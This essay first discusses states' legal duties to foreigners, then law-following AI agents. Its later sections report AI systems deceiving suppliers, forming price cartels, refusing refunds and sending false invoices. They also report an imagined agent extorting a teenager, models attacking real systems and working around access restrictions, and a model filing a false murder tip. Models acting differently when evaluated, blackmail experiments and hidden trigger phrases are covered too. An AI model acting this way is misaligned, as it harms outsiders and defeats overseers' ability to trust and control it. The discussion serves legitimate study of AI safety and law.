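Benvenisti bases a state's duties to foreigners partly on self-determination, a people's right to run its own affairs. The citizens of a small country may vote in every election and still have little control over their lives if a larger neighbour takes the decisions that matter most to them. He also bases these duties on the equal moral worth of all people. He accepts that a government may have good reasons to put its citizens first, but it has to be able to justify leaving foreigners out.

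The last reason is that every state keeps most of humanity off a part of the earth that nobody made. Benvenisti (2015), in *The Paradoxes of Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity*, traces this worry to Cicero, who compared the world to a theatre where a spectator has a right to the seat he has taken, but only until the show ends. Kant similarly wrote that originally nobody had more right than anyone else to be in a particular place.

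A state that keeps people out therefore owes them a reason. Benvenisti cites the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought the main justification for giving governments territory was the need to prevent the people using it from harming one another. If Sidgwick was right, a government that lets a factory poison the next country's river weakens its claim to keep that country's people out.

Christopher McCrudden (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, an online debate about the article, objected that Benvenisti seems to think humanity once handed out territory to states, and gives no historical evidence that it did. Benvenisti replied there that individual people come before states because of their inherent dignity, and that they entrust states with power. The argument about land probably doesn't need the history anyway. A woman who inherits the only well in a dry valley owes her thirsty neighbours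 an explanation if she locks it, however her family came to own it.

McCrudden's other doubt is harder to answer. Equal moral worth may require only that states respect foreigners' human rights, not that they consider foreigners in every decision, including how to use their own minerals. Benvenisti relies on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which affirms the equal dignity of all people but doesn't settle how much governments owe to those they don't govern.

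### Weighing, hearing and accommodating

According to Benvenisti's summary in *AJIL Symposium* (2013), a government must take foreigners' interests into account when it makes and carries out policy, and must give those affected a voice in the decision. It must accommodate their interests when it loses nothing by doing so, and in a catastrophe it may have to do so at some loss. These duties bind parliaments and courts as well as ministers, and they apply whether or not other governments fulfil theirs.

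The duty to accommodate is limited. A government doesn't have to spare its neighbours a good deal of trouble, even at small expense, unless the trouble amounts to a catastrophe. Hamilton thought a nation could do others an essential good when it suffered no real harm, and Benvenisti requires roughly that. Emer de Vattel, an eighteenth-century Swiss lawyer whom Benvenisti counts as a predecessor, went further. He wrote that a state owes another in real need whatever help it can give "without neglecting the duties it owes to itself", which could include help that costs money.

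Benvenisti also thinks governments should account for failing to help foreigners, not only for harming them. He cites a case in which India's Supreme Court refused the drug company Novartis extended patent protection. The judges endorsed the Indian parliament's wish to make life-saving medicines available to poor people, including those outside India.

Under these duties, a country that outbids its starving neighbour for grain so that its own people can have cake would at least have to consider the neighbour's hunger and hear its views. Benvenisti would presumably count a famine as the kind of catastrophe in which the country should give up the cake.

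He cares most about the duty to hear people. He complains that global taxes for the poor still treat them as objects rather than as agents. His emphasis on hearing foreigners also separates his trusteeship from the colonial kind, because it gives them a voice in a government's decisions without giving that government any right to enter their country. He prefers "trustee" to gentler words such as "steward" because the word's bad history gives people reason to be suspicious of anyone who claims the role.

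### Deciding together

Benvenisti's minimum allows a government to license a plant after listening to foreign fishermen and carefully considering how it would affect their fish. On Criddle and Fox-Decent's theory, the government would still be dictating terms to an equal, like a householder who fences a disputed boundary without the neighbour's agreement.

Fox-Decent and Criddle argue that international law makes states joint stewards of the earth's surface. They used this idea to explain why states must share the care of refugees. Their book *Mandatory Cooperation Under International Law* (2026) extends the duty to cooperate to rivers, oceans, pollution and other matters of common concern. Sovereignty doesn't exempt a state from this duty, because its neighbours are sovereign too.

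A state must show *due regard* for other states' interests, so it may not exercise its own rights as if theirs did not exist. It must negotiate in good faith and, if the talks fail, seek a peaceful settlement, from a court or arbitrator if necessary, since nobody should be the judge in their own case.

These duties rule out two extreme positions on shared rivers. One is the position of the American attorney general Judson Harmon, who advised in 1895 that the United States could take as much water as it liked from the Rio Grande, whatever this did to Mexico. The other is that a downstream country could claim a veto over anything that happens upstream.

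In 1957 an arbitration tribunal ruled on France's plan to divert water from Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees to a power station and return the same amount to the river before it reached Spain. Spain argued that France needed its consent. The tribunal held that France had to consult Spain in good faith and give reasonable weight to its interests, but could go ahead without an agreement.

The duty to seek a judge has less support in existing law. France and Spain had both agreed to the arbitration, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if they have accepted its authority. Even the duty to negotiate has limits. In 2018 the court held that Chile had no legal obligation to negotiate with Bolivia about restoring the access to the Pacific that Bolivia had lost in a nineteenth-century war. Criddle and Fox-Decent can argue that sovereign equality makes little sense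 if the stronger state always decides, but that is partly an argument for changing the law.

### The rule against serious harm

In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide down the Columbia valley into the United States, where it damaged crops and trees. In 1938 an arbitration tribunal ordered Canada to pay $78,000. In its final decision in 1941, the tribunal stated that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another country, if the consequences are serious and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing.

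The tribunal let the smelter keep operating, but it limited the fumes and required compensation for any damage that still occurred. Like the owner of the *Reynolds*, the smelter's operator could continue a useful activity, but the neighbours did not have to bear the cost of the damage.

Later decisions made the rule more general. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. States now have a duty of *due diligence*, which requires them to take reasonable measures to prevent significant harm to other countries. A state does not breach this duty merely because a well-maintained pipeline bursts, and the duty does not cover trivial harm.

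The rule against serious harm covers much less than Benvenisti's duties do. If a country attracts its neighbour's factories by cutting taxes, the neighbour may lose thousands of jobs, but this is more like opening a rival burger stand than poisoning a river, so the rule doesn't apply. Benvenisti would still expect the government to consider those workers. Where the rule does apply, it is stricter than his minimum, because a state may have to spend money to prevent the harm.

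On 23 July 2025 the court applied the rule to greenhouse gases in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, an advisory opinion for the United Nations General Assembly. It held unanimously that states must prevent significant harm to the climate. UNRIC's *Climate*, a United Nations summary, explains that this duty comes partly from customary law, so it binds countries that have not joined the climate treaties. *A landmark climate verdict*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, says states owe the duty to the international community as a whole. An advisory opinion is not binding, but it is strong evidence of what the law requires.

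International Law Blog's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations* (2026) also quotes the court's reference to the idea that "present generations are trustees of humanity". The trustees here are everyone now alive and the beneficiaries are people not yet born, so the phrase does not make Germany a trustee for people who live in Bangladesh today, even though it seems to endorse Benvenisti's theory. Völkerrechtsblog's *Custom Entrenchment Interpretation* adds that the court treated this idea as a guide to interpreting other rules and not as a separate obligation.

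Benvenisti knows that the phrase concerns future generations. In a later essay (abstract in International Law Reporter's *Benvenisti*, 2026), he argues that the opinion still supports him because the court rejected the view that a state is responsible only to its own people. The court did reject that view, but someone who accepted only the rule against serious harm could reject it too.

### A dam above the border

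Suppose a country plans a dam that would produce electricity worth $40 million a year. Each spring its operators would have to release enough water to flood a farming valley across the border, ruining crops worth $10 million. Releasing the water three weeks earlier, before the farmers sow, would reduce the loss to $6 million at no cost to the operators. Embankments costing $2 million a year would prevent the remaining loss. The dam's cheap electricity would also cost a power company in the downstream country $3 million a year in sales.

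On Harmon's view, the upstream government could ignore all of this. On Benvenisti's, it must consider the farmers and the power company and give them a hearing. The hearing may be how its engineers learn when the farmers sow. Once they know, the government must release the water early, because doing so is free. But it doesn't have to build the embankments, even though they would prevent three times as much damage as they cost. It would have to build them only if the floods threatened a catastrophe, such as the loss of many lives. If it refused, it would have to explain why to the farmers.

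Under the rule against serious harm, the upstream government must study the likely effects before it builds and warn the other country about them. It almost certainly has to pay for the embankments too. The yearly loss of $6 million in crops is significant and foreseeable, and a country that earns $40 million from the dam can reasonably spend $2 million to prevent it. The power company is owed nothing, since it has only lost customers.

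The answer is less clear if the valley is too steep for embankments. The upstream government can't defend the floods merely by pointing out that it gains more than the farmers lose. Under the approach in the *Trail Smelter* case, it would at least have to compensate them. The 1997 United Nations convention on international rivers is less strict. It requires a state that has taken all appropriate measures to consult the other side about reducing the harm and, where appropriate, about compensation. The farmers could reasonably object that flooding their land on purpose every spring is closer to trespass than to an accident.

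The duties Criddle and Fox-Decent describe are mainly about who settles such questions. The upstream government would have to negotiate before building, perhaps offering the valley cheap electricity in return for some flooding. The downstream government would also have to negotiate honestly, so it could not demand half the dam's income just because it could cause delay. If they still disagreed about the embankments, they should ask an arbitrator. The upstream government could then build the dam on the arbitrator's terms, even if its neighbour disliked them.

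Hungary and Czechoslovakia had a real dispute of this kind over a system of dams on the Danube, which they had agreed in 1977 to build together. Hungary abandoned its part, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into a canal on its own side. The International Court of Justice found in 1997 that both had broken the law, Hungary by abandoning the work and Czechoslovakia by diverting the river unilaterally. It told Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited the project, to negotiate. Slovakia returned to the court within a year, complaining that Hungary would not carry out the judgment.

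### Whether the duties protect anyone

A farmer whose field is flooded may take little comfort in knowing that a foreign ministry considered his interests. Benvenisti partly concedes this. In 2013 he discussed Australia's case against Japan, which had issued permits to kill whales in the Antarctic and maintained that they were for scientific research. His theory would require Japan to give evidence for its scientific claims and take other countries' views seriously, but would leave the final decision to Japan. He called this an "imperfect" obligation, one that no court could enforce, but argued that governments do respond to public shaming.

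The International Court of Justice went further than his minimum in 2014, when it ruled by twelve votes to four that Japan's whaling programme was not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke the permits. Once a state has to give reasons, judges can check whether those reasons are sound. But the court was applying a whaling treaty, not a general duty to foreigners. Japan later withdrew from that treaty and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

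Armin von Bogdandy and Dana Schmalz extend Benvenisti's image of the high-rise to include families with special voting rights in the owners' association and a mansion out of town, where they can go when they tire of the neighbours. A hearing before a powerful country's officials does little to change this inequality. Von Bogdandy and Schmalz would rely more on international institutions, which they think could settle some issues more effectively and include more of the people concerned.

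Benvenisti is sympathetic but worries that such institutions could leave too little room for democratic debate within each country. He also says he kept the duties small because nobody has yet worked out how states should share larger burdens. That is a sensible reason for caution about global taxes, but it does little to justify letting the upstream government refuse to spend $2 million on embankments, since only one state is causing the floods and the cost doesn't need to be shared.

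### Whether anyone can enforce them

Jan Klabbers (2013), in *AJIL Symposium*, praised the article but thought it left large questions open, including which outsiders a government must consider and what others should do about a state that never considers any. Philosophers disagree about the first question. Robert Goodin would include everyone a decision might possibly affect, so the dam's planners might have to hear from coal miners on another continent. Nancy Fraser would include only people subject to the same governing arrangements.

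McCrudden gives a harder example, the argument among British politicians about whether to obey the European Court of Human Rights on prisoners' right to vote. He thought their defiance could encourage much less democratic governments to ignore the court. If so, did members of the British parliament owe something to those countries' citizens when they debated British prisons? Benvenisti accepts that the duties he proposes reach this far. Many people would find that excessive, and a member of parliament would have trouble knowing when she had complied.

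Klabbers also points to contrary evidence in the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010. Uruguay had approved pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina without first informing Argentina, as their treaty required. The International Court of Justice declared that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and consult, but found no proof of unlawful pollution and let the one operating mill stay open. It also found that the texts Argentina relied on created no duty to consult the people who lived nearby.

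Courts can sometimes apply a vague duty. Judges have long decided whether officials considered the relevant facts and gave honest reasons, and Benvenisti wants to extend this review to how governments treat foreigners. Due diligence was once vague too, but courts have gradually made it more definite. Verfassungsblog (2026) reports that in January 2026 a court in The Hague relied on the 2025 climate opinion when assessing Dutch climate policy in a case about the Caribbean island of Bonaire. However, Bonaire is part of the Netherlands, so the court was protecting people the Dutch state already governs.

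Frédéric Mégret (2018), in *Preface*, raises a problem for Criddle and Fox-Decent that also applies to Benvenisti. He expects their theory to be most convincing when it supports duties that international lawyers already accept, which is also when it is least useful. In the case of the dam, the upstream government's lawyers would probably tell it to build the embankments even without a theory of trusteeship. The theory would make more difference to the power company, which has no claim under the existing rule, but that is where the government is most likely to answer that it owes a foreign competitor nothing.

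## AI agents that serve their principals within the law

The limits on what principals may do through other people work partly because those people have duties of their own, and an injured outsider can sue them. A government that wants to flood its neighbour's valley illegally needs engineers to open the gates, and some of them may refuse. A landowner who wants a broker to lie about her well has to find one who is willing.

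AI agents increasingly buy, sell and negotiate for their principals. Nobody can sue or jail an AI agent, and it has no reputation to lose unless its developers give it some equivalent.

### Law-followers and henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to be loyal to their principals only within the law. A *law-following AI* would try to get the landowner the best price for her land, but would refuse to tell buyers falsely that the well never runs dry.

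O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an *AI henchman*, which is just as loyal but breaks the law whenever that serves its principal on balance. A henchman weighs the risks, so they compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because the harm of being caught with the drugs far outweighs the benefit of a faster journey.

Suppose the lie about the well would add $30,000 to the price, and a buyer who sued successfully would cost the landowner $50,000. If one deceived buyer in five wins such a case, the lie costs her $10,000 on average, so a henchman tells it. If four in five win, the lie costs $40,000 and the henchman tells the truth. The buyer's protection against a henchman therefore depends on how likely he is to discover the lie and win in court. A law-following AI would not lie to him in either case.

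Some people, like Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr.'s "bad man", care only about the material consequences of breaking the law. If they commit crimes, their human accomplices may panic, boast or testify against them in return for a lighter sentence. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an AI henchman would have no selfish reason to betray its principal, and someone could erase its memory. It might also hide its crimes from the principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them.

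In one of their imagined cases, set in 2028, a criminal gang puts an AI agent into an online chat group for cryptocurrency investors and orders it to find and extort members who have recently made a lot of money. A sixteen-year-old boy posts a picture of his account, which has grown from $1,000 to over $100,000. On its own, the agent picks him as a target, works out who he is, fabricates humiliating pictures of him and threatens to send them to hundreds of people he knows unless he hands over 90% of the money. He pays within a day.

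Few people would want an agent like that. But O'Keefe and colleagues expect that many ordinary people wouldn't mind if their agents broke the law in small ways for them, and that developers would have less reason to sell agents that refuse. A landowner whose agent tells the truth about the well may miss out on $30,000 that her less scrupulous neighbour gets.

### Why lawsuits may not be enough

The law could leave the design of AI agents alone and make their principals pay for any damage the agents cause. This approach would have the same problem as Dalley's theory of agency law, under which a builder can keep trespassing on her neighbour's field as long as she pays for the damage. A human driver working for her could at least refuse to cross the field, but an AI agent designed to obey her even when that meant breaking the law would not refuse.

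O'Keefe and colleagues would rather prevent the wrong. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig between laws that threaten a penalty afterwards, such as a speeding fine, and designs that make the conduct difficult, such as a speed bump. Software is entirely a human design, so its makers have more control over what it does than a legislature has over drivers.

They also argue from the lawful-instructions rule in agency law, and from companies and governments, the two kinds of powerful artificial actor that already exist. Besides fining companies that misbehave and setting rules on corporate purposes and directors' loyalty, the law can bar people who have violated certain laws from running publicly traded companies. Governments are subject to similar controls. In the United States, several branches of government normally have to cooperate to imprison someone, Congress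 can remove officials for serious crimes, and the armed forces and the FBI generally don't employ convicted felons.

Companies and governments act only through people, so the law screens those people and gives them duties. If AI agents take over these people's jobs, the screening will achieve little unless it covers them too. This is a good argument for some kind of check on AI agents, but weaker evidence that the check would work, since companies with well-qualified directors still break the law fairly often.

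The case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest in government, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, describe a tax authority whose AI agents choose political opponents for audits and leave no record of a decision that anyone could challenge in court. They also consider a president who orders the assassination of a rival. Human soldiers would have a duty to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed, but AI agents trained only to be loyal would have no such reason to refuse. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress could fund government AI agents only after officials showed that the agents would follow the law.

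They are more cautious about private principals. They think it is obviously better for a private person's AI agent to follow the law, but they don't claim that the state should ban agents that don't, because the police and civil courts may be enough of a safeguard. An AI agent also wouldn't have to obey every law perfectly. The longer article gives priority to constitutional law, the central parts of criminal law and basic tort law, and accepts that an agent might sometimes take a legal risk. Basic tort law presumably includes fraud and trespass, so the buyer and the builder's neighbour would be covered.

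A law-following AI could still do a good deal of harm. It could outbid a family for a house, undercut a burger stand until it closed or, while running a family trust, drop a buyer who had relied on a handshake. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that the law is not a complete guide to morality and that some training in ethics is probably desirable. But they are wary of relying on it, partly because developers would be choosing the ethics for everyone. They mention the public anger when Google's Gemini model produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers. In democracies, the public at least has a say in making the laws.

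The New Jersey judges who ruled against Grace Pierce had a similar worry about doctors who followed their personal morals, and the worry is stronger for a company whose model talks to millions of people. But outsiders often have no vote. The farmers below the dam had no say in the upstream country's laws, and an AI agent that followed those laws exactly might help to flood their land.

### Giving legal duties to something that is not a person

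O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan admit that telling AI agents to follow the law is currently a bit like telling cows or rocks to follow it. The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons. If the landowner's AI agent lies to the buyer about the well, it does not commit fraud, because it owes the buyer no legal duty.

Whether an AI agent can commit a tort hardly matters if the landowner ordered the lie, since she is liable for deliberately using a tool to defraud someone. It matters more if she told the agent only to get the best price it could, and it made up the story itself. An employer is liable for a lie like this by a human employee because the employee has committed a tort. If the AI agent can't commit a tort, that rule doesn't make the landowner liable, and the buyer needs another ground for suing her or the developer.

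O'Keefe and colleagues propose making AI agents *legal actors*, which have legal duties but not necessarily rights. Small children are roughly the reverse, because the law protects them but expects little of them. In their view, an AI agent can have duties because it can read a law, work out whether an action would break it and act accordingly. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that its owner was about to commit murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

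Language models can work with the ordinary wording of statutes and judgments. This largely answers earlier writers' objection that programmers would have to translate each law into computer code, which is hopeless for a rule such as "take reasonable care".

Slavery is an ugly precedent for duties without rights. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge it and reject it as a model. They leave open whether some AI systems might have interests that deserve legal protection.

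A simpler solution would be to say that an AI agent has broken the law whenever it does something that would be illegal for a human. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) calls this the *fictive approach*. It needs no new legal category, and people already reason this way about the King of England, whose acts can be lawful or unlawful even if nobody can prosecute him.

O'Keefe prefers actual duties, mainly because AI agents may come to act in ways that no human could. Suppose an agent negotiates with three hundred suppliers at once by making copies of itself. One copy learns that a rival's price is $1.35, and another tells a supplier that it is $1.00. Fraud normally requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. It doesn't help a court to ask what a human would have known in this position, because no human has ever been in it.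 The fictive approach also can't handle laws written only for AI agents, since a human could never break them.

These are good reasons. Giving the agent actual duties would let judges and legislators develop an answer that suits AI agents, instead of stretching one that suits people, but a court would still have to work out what three hundred copies knew.

Imposing legal duties on AI agents may take less legal change than it sounds. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds that Spain and the United Kingdom already have entities that have duties but are not legal persons. A Spanish investment fund, for example, has its own tax number and assets, can be sued in its own name, and needs a regulator's approval to operate. English law allows some claims against a ship. An AI agent could similarly have its own fund to compensate people it injured, and a regulator could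 withdraw its access to computing power if it kept breaking the law.

These examples are more useful for understanding compensation than obedience to the law. The Spanish fund relies on the people who run it to read the regulations and worry about the regulator. A cargo owner may recover money by suing a ship, but the lawsuit doesn't make the ship itself more careful.

Hernandez Delgado discusses a scheme drafted by Gabriel Weil, a law professor, to give an AI agent a reason to perform well. Trusted human intermediaries make contracts on the agent's behalf. If the agent performs well, the other party owes the intermediaries a benefit, which they have promised to pass on in whatever form the agent has asked for. The agent couldn't enforce that promise, so it would depend on their honour. The scheme also assumes that the agent wants something they can provide.

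### Whether an AI agent would obey

Hernandez Delgado's main doubts are technical. An AI agent might follow the law while its developers are testing it and stop once they are no longer watching. She calls this *performative compliance* and cites experiments in which models behaved differently when they seemed to be under evaluation. In other experiments from 2025, models given control of a simulated company's email used blackmail, sometimes despite explicit instructions not to.

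Some of this evidence is out of date. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and ran the blackmail experiments, has since reported substantial progress on the original tests. But its researchers have also described newer cases in which AI agents altered records or hid a change to a program. The progress on the blackmail tests is reassuring only if it carries over to situations those tests did not include.

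O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also raise much the same problem. They ask how anyone could be sure that an agent would behave as well unwatched as watched, or that nobody had built in a secret phrase that would make it misbehave. The two sides disagree mainly about whether training a model to follow the law is any easier than training it to have good values.

Hernandez Delgado thinks that following the law is not an adequate substitute for moral judgement. An agent that follows only the letter of the law will look for the closest thing to the forbidden act that the wording allows. To follow the spirit of the law, an agent has to understand the law's purpose, which requires the moral judgement that law-following was supposed to avoid.

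Suppose the landowner's agent tells a buyer that the well was full when a surveyor checked it in April. This is true but leaves out the well's condition in August. Most courts would treat a half-truth this misleading as a false statement, so even following the existing law takes some judgement about what is fair to the buyer, which supports Hernandez Delgado's position. A defender of law-following can reply that judges have decided thousands of disputes about misleading sellers and given their reasons, so developers could check an agent's answers against those decisions, whereas they have no comparable record for good values in general.

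Hernandez Delgado would keep the proposal but add a test to catch agents whose compliance depends on context, training that makes lawful conduct part of how a model describes itself, and monitoring after release. These measures would be useful whichever standard the developers chose.

### The person on the other side of the deal

Part of the trouble may be that the people who build AI agents have thought mostly about users. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare agency law with how computer scientists usually think about agents. Both fields deal with incomplete instructions. For example, a user sent a shopping agent to buy eggs, and it paid $31.43 for a dozen, including fees. A lawyer would ask whether the user had impliedly authorized such a price. But agency law also covers the third parties an agent deals with, and Riedl and Desai find that computer science has neglected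 them.

Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. As Riedl and Desai describe these aims, honesty includes giving accurate information without misleading the user, and an agent that bluffs a seller hasn't misled its user. Harmlessness mostly concerns offensive language and dangerous requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Bluffing a seller into accepting $50 too little doesn't obviously fall into either category.

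Riedl and Desai are particularly concerned about disclosure. People often care whom they are dealing with, as the theatre managers did when Mr Said sent a friend to buy his ticket, and they also need to know whom to sue. A human agent who conceals that he is acting for someone else can usually be held to the contract himself. But if an AI agent orders a hundred chairs and nobody pays, the shop gains nothing by holding the agent to the contract, so it needs to know who sent the agent. Riedl and Desai propose that developers treat disclosure as part of honesty and harmlessness.

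Developers' published rules for their models give outsiders some protection. O'Keefe and colleagues quote two early examples. Under Anthropic's 2023 "constitution", Claude was to prefer the answer "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". In February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, stated that they "must not engage in illegal activity". OpenAI's rule protects outsiders as far as the law does. Anthropic's wording also covered manipulation, much of which is legal.

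The longer constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 deals with outsiders more directly. Under it, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests. This standard is close to the legal duties of the landowner's broker, but it is stricter about bluffing over the lowest price a client would accept. A negotiator following it would decline to answer rather than bluff.

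O'Keefe and colleagues caution that it is unclear how well models follow such rules in practice.

### Lying to suppliers in a simulated business

People who use an agent to do something dishonest often don't ask for it outright. O'Keefe and colleagues quote Nils Köbis and two other researchers, who observed in 2021 that people tend to name the result they want and "turn a blind eye" to how the agent gets it.

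Köbis and colleagues later tested this in experiments published in *Nature* in 2025. Participants could earn more if their agent reported a higher die roll than the true one. They asked for more cheating when they could set a machine a general goal than when they had to spell out what it should report. When people gave plainly dishonest instructions in words, language models followed them far more often than human agents did. Specific warnings against cheating reduced the models' cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. Only the researchers, who paid for the false reports, lost money, so the experiments show little about how the models would treat someone with more to lose.

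Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives them a general goal of this kind in *Vending-Bench 2*. A model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is the money in its bank account at the end. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. In a second version, the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

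Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports September 2026 tests of three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each model ran the business alone six times, and the three then competed in four Arena games. Models sometimes misremember prices, so the researchers counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or its written reasoning showed it had made the number up. They compared the results with those of two earlier models.

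| Model | Average final balance | Conduct towards others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
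| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda and had asked to pay $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told a second supplier that the first was charging $1.00, and the second matched that price. In another run, it reduced each price it had actually paid by about a fifth and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

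If a human had quoted these prices, it could well have been fraud, as when a house agent invents a rival bidder. Nobody had told the models to lie or collude. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. Its customers also did badly, receiving only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games.

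The tests can't establish that Opus 5 acted as a henchman, although its conduct looks like that of one. A henchman breaks the law when it expects to get away with it, whereas Opus 5 may have failed to apply what it had worked out earlier. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying how likely suppliers are to discover a lie and how serious the consequences would be. If a model lies less when the risk goes up, it is weighing the penalty against the gain from lying, while a law-following model would be honest at any level of risk.

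GPT-6 Astra made the most money without lying, so a model can do well in this test and still be honest, but this doesn't show that lying is unprofitable. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models but made less money. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8, though it joined some cartels. Novak's *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (2026) gives Andon Labs' explanation that Anthropic had removed training that taught business skills and resistance to dishonest counterparts but also encouraged dishonest dealing. If so, Opus 4.8 may have earned less because it was worse at business, not because it was honest.

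Good behaviour in one model also didn't carry over to the next. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5, tested a few weeks after Opus 4.8, lied to a supplier about a competing offer. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in nine of twelve runs.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that the models faced some adversarial suppliers in the simulation. A buyer who has just been cheated has good reason to be suspicious, and might have some excuse for bluffing the supplier who cheated him. But that would not excuse lying to a different supplier who had done nothing wrong.

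A bigger problem is that models may know the businesses they deal with in a test aren't real. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, described Andon Labs' test of Claude Fable 5.2, which suspected throughout the simulated year that it was being tested. It recalled details from the research paper about the benchmark, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, and suspected that the businesses it traded with were fake. It was right about much of this. But a model's honesty or dishonesty towards a supplier it believes is imaginary is weak evidence of how it would treat a real one.

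### Real strangers

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) reports an experiment in which AI models dealt with real people. The startup Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models $300 and an unlocked computer, and told it to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours, the models sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing.

Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that the service providers blocked it. It switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices immediately. A person who knowingly sent such invoices would probably have been attempting fraud. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers on an internet forum and sent them so many messages that one complained publicly. As described, the test ran each model only once, so it shows that such conduct can happen but not how often.

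Andon Labs also tried real businesses, under stricter rules. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company got $1,000, and that the rules required easy refunds and banned unsolicited contact with customers. All fifteen companies lost money, and together they made twelve sales. The ban on unsolicited contact rules out the worst of what Bottleneck Labs saw, but twelve sales are too few to tell how these models would treat customers in general.

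No one in these business tests ordered a model to wrong a particular person, so the tests are better evidence of what an AI agent does when its principal isn't watching than of whether it would refuse a direct order, as the broker may. The tests also concentrate on lies, broken promises and cartels, most of which the law already forbids. They leave open how an AI agent would treat someone it could lawfully ruin, and a score based on profit gives it no reason to spare that person.

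Models have also harmed outsiders when there was no profit to be made. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that several of its models had acted against real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had mistakenly given them access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and an unreleased research model attacked other outside systems. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

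A human security tester who attacked the wrong company because his employer had told him it was a drill would have a fairly good excuse. But when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of harming someone. Anthropic called the conduct misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid what they had done. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told a model to carry out a cyberattack.

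On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed an incident that occurred outside any cyberattack exercise. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, with a form for sending information to the police. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street where the murder took place, although the page contained no description.

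According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not mention forms. This is a small example of Hernandez Delgado's worry about the letter of a rule, since a person with the same list would have understood that it didn't permit lying to the police about a murder. It would also have been difficult to say who had committed an offence, because the people who wrote the instructions didn't know about the message and the model that sent it had no legal duties.

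The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective acted on it. The department said the two months Anthropic took to detect and report the message were unacceptable. Anthropic also found that Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that its owners charged for. It has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

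## An AI as trustee for humanity

The AI agents that lied to suppliers and to the Philadelphia police each worked for a single company. A far more powerful AI might one day act for all of humanity. Its beneficiaries would then include the suppliers and the police, and the third parties would be animals, other AI systems and perhaps beings on other planets.

### A promise and a proposal

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It expected to need a great deal of money, and it promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. This was meant to stop OpenAI from favouring its investors and staff over everyone else. The Charter does not cover what OpenAI might do to other beings for humanity's sake.

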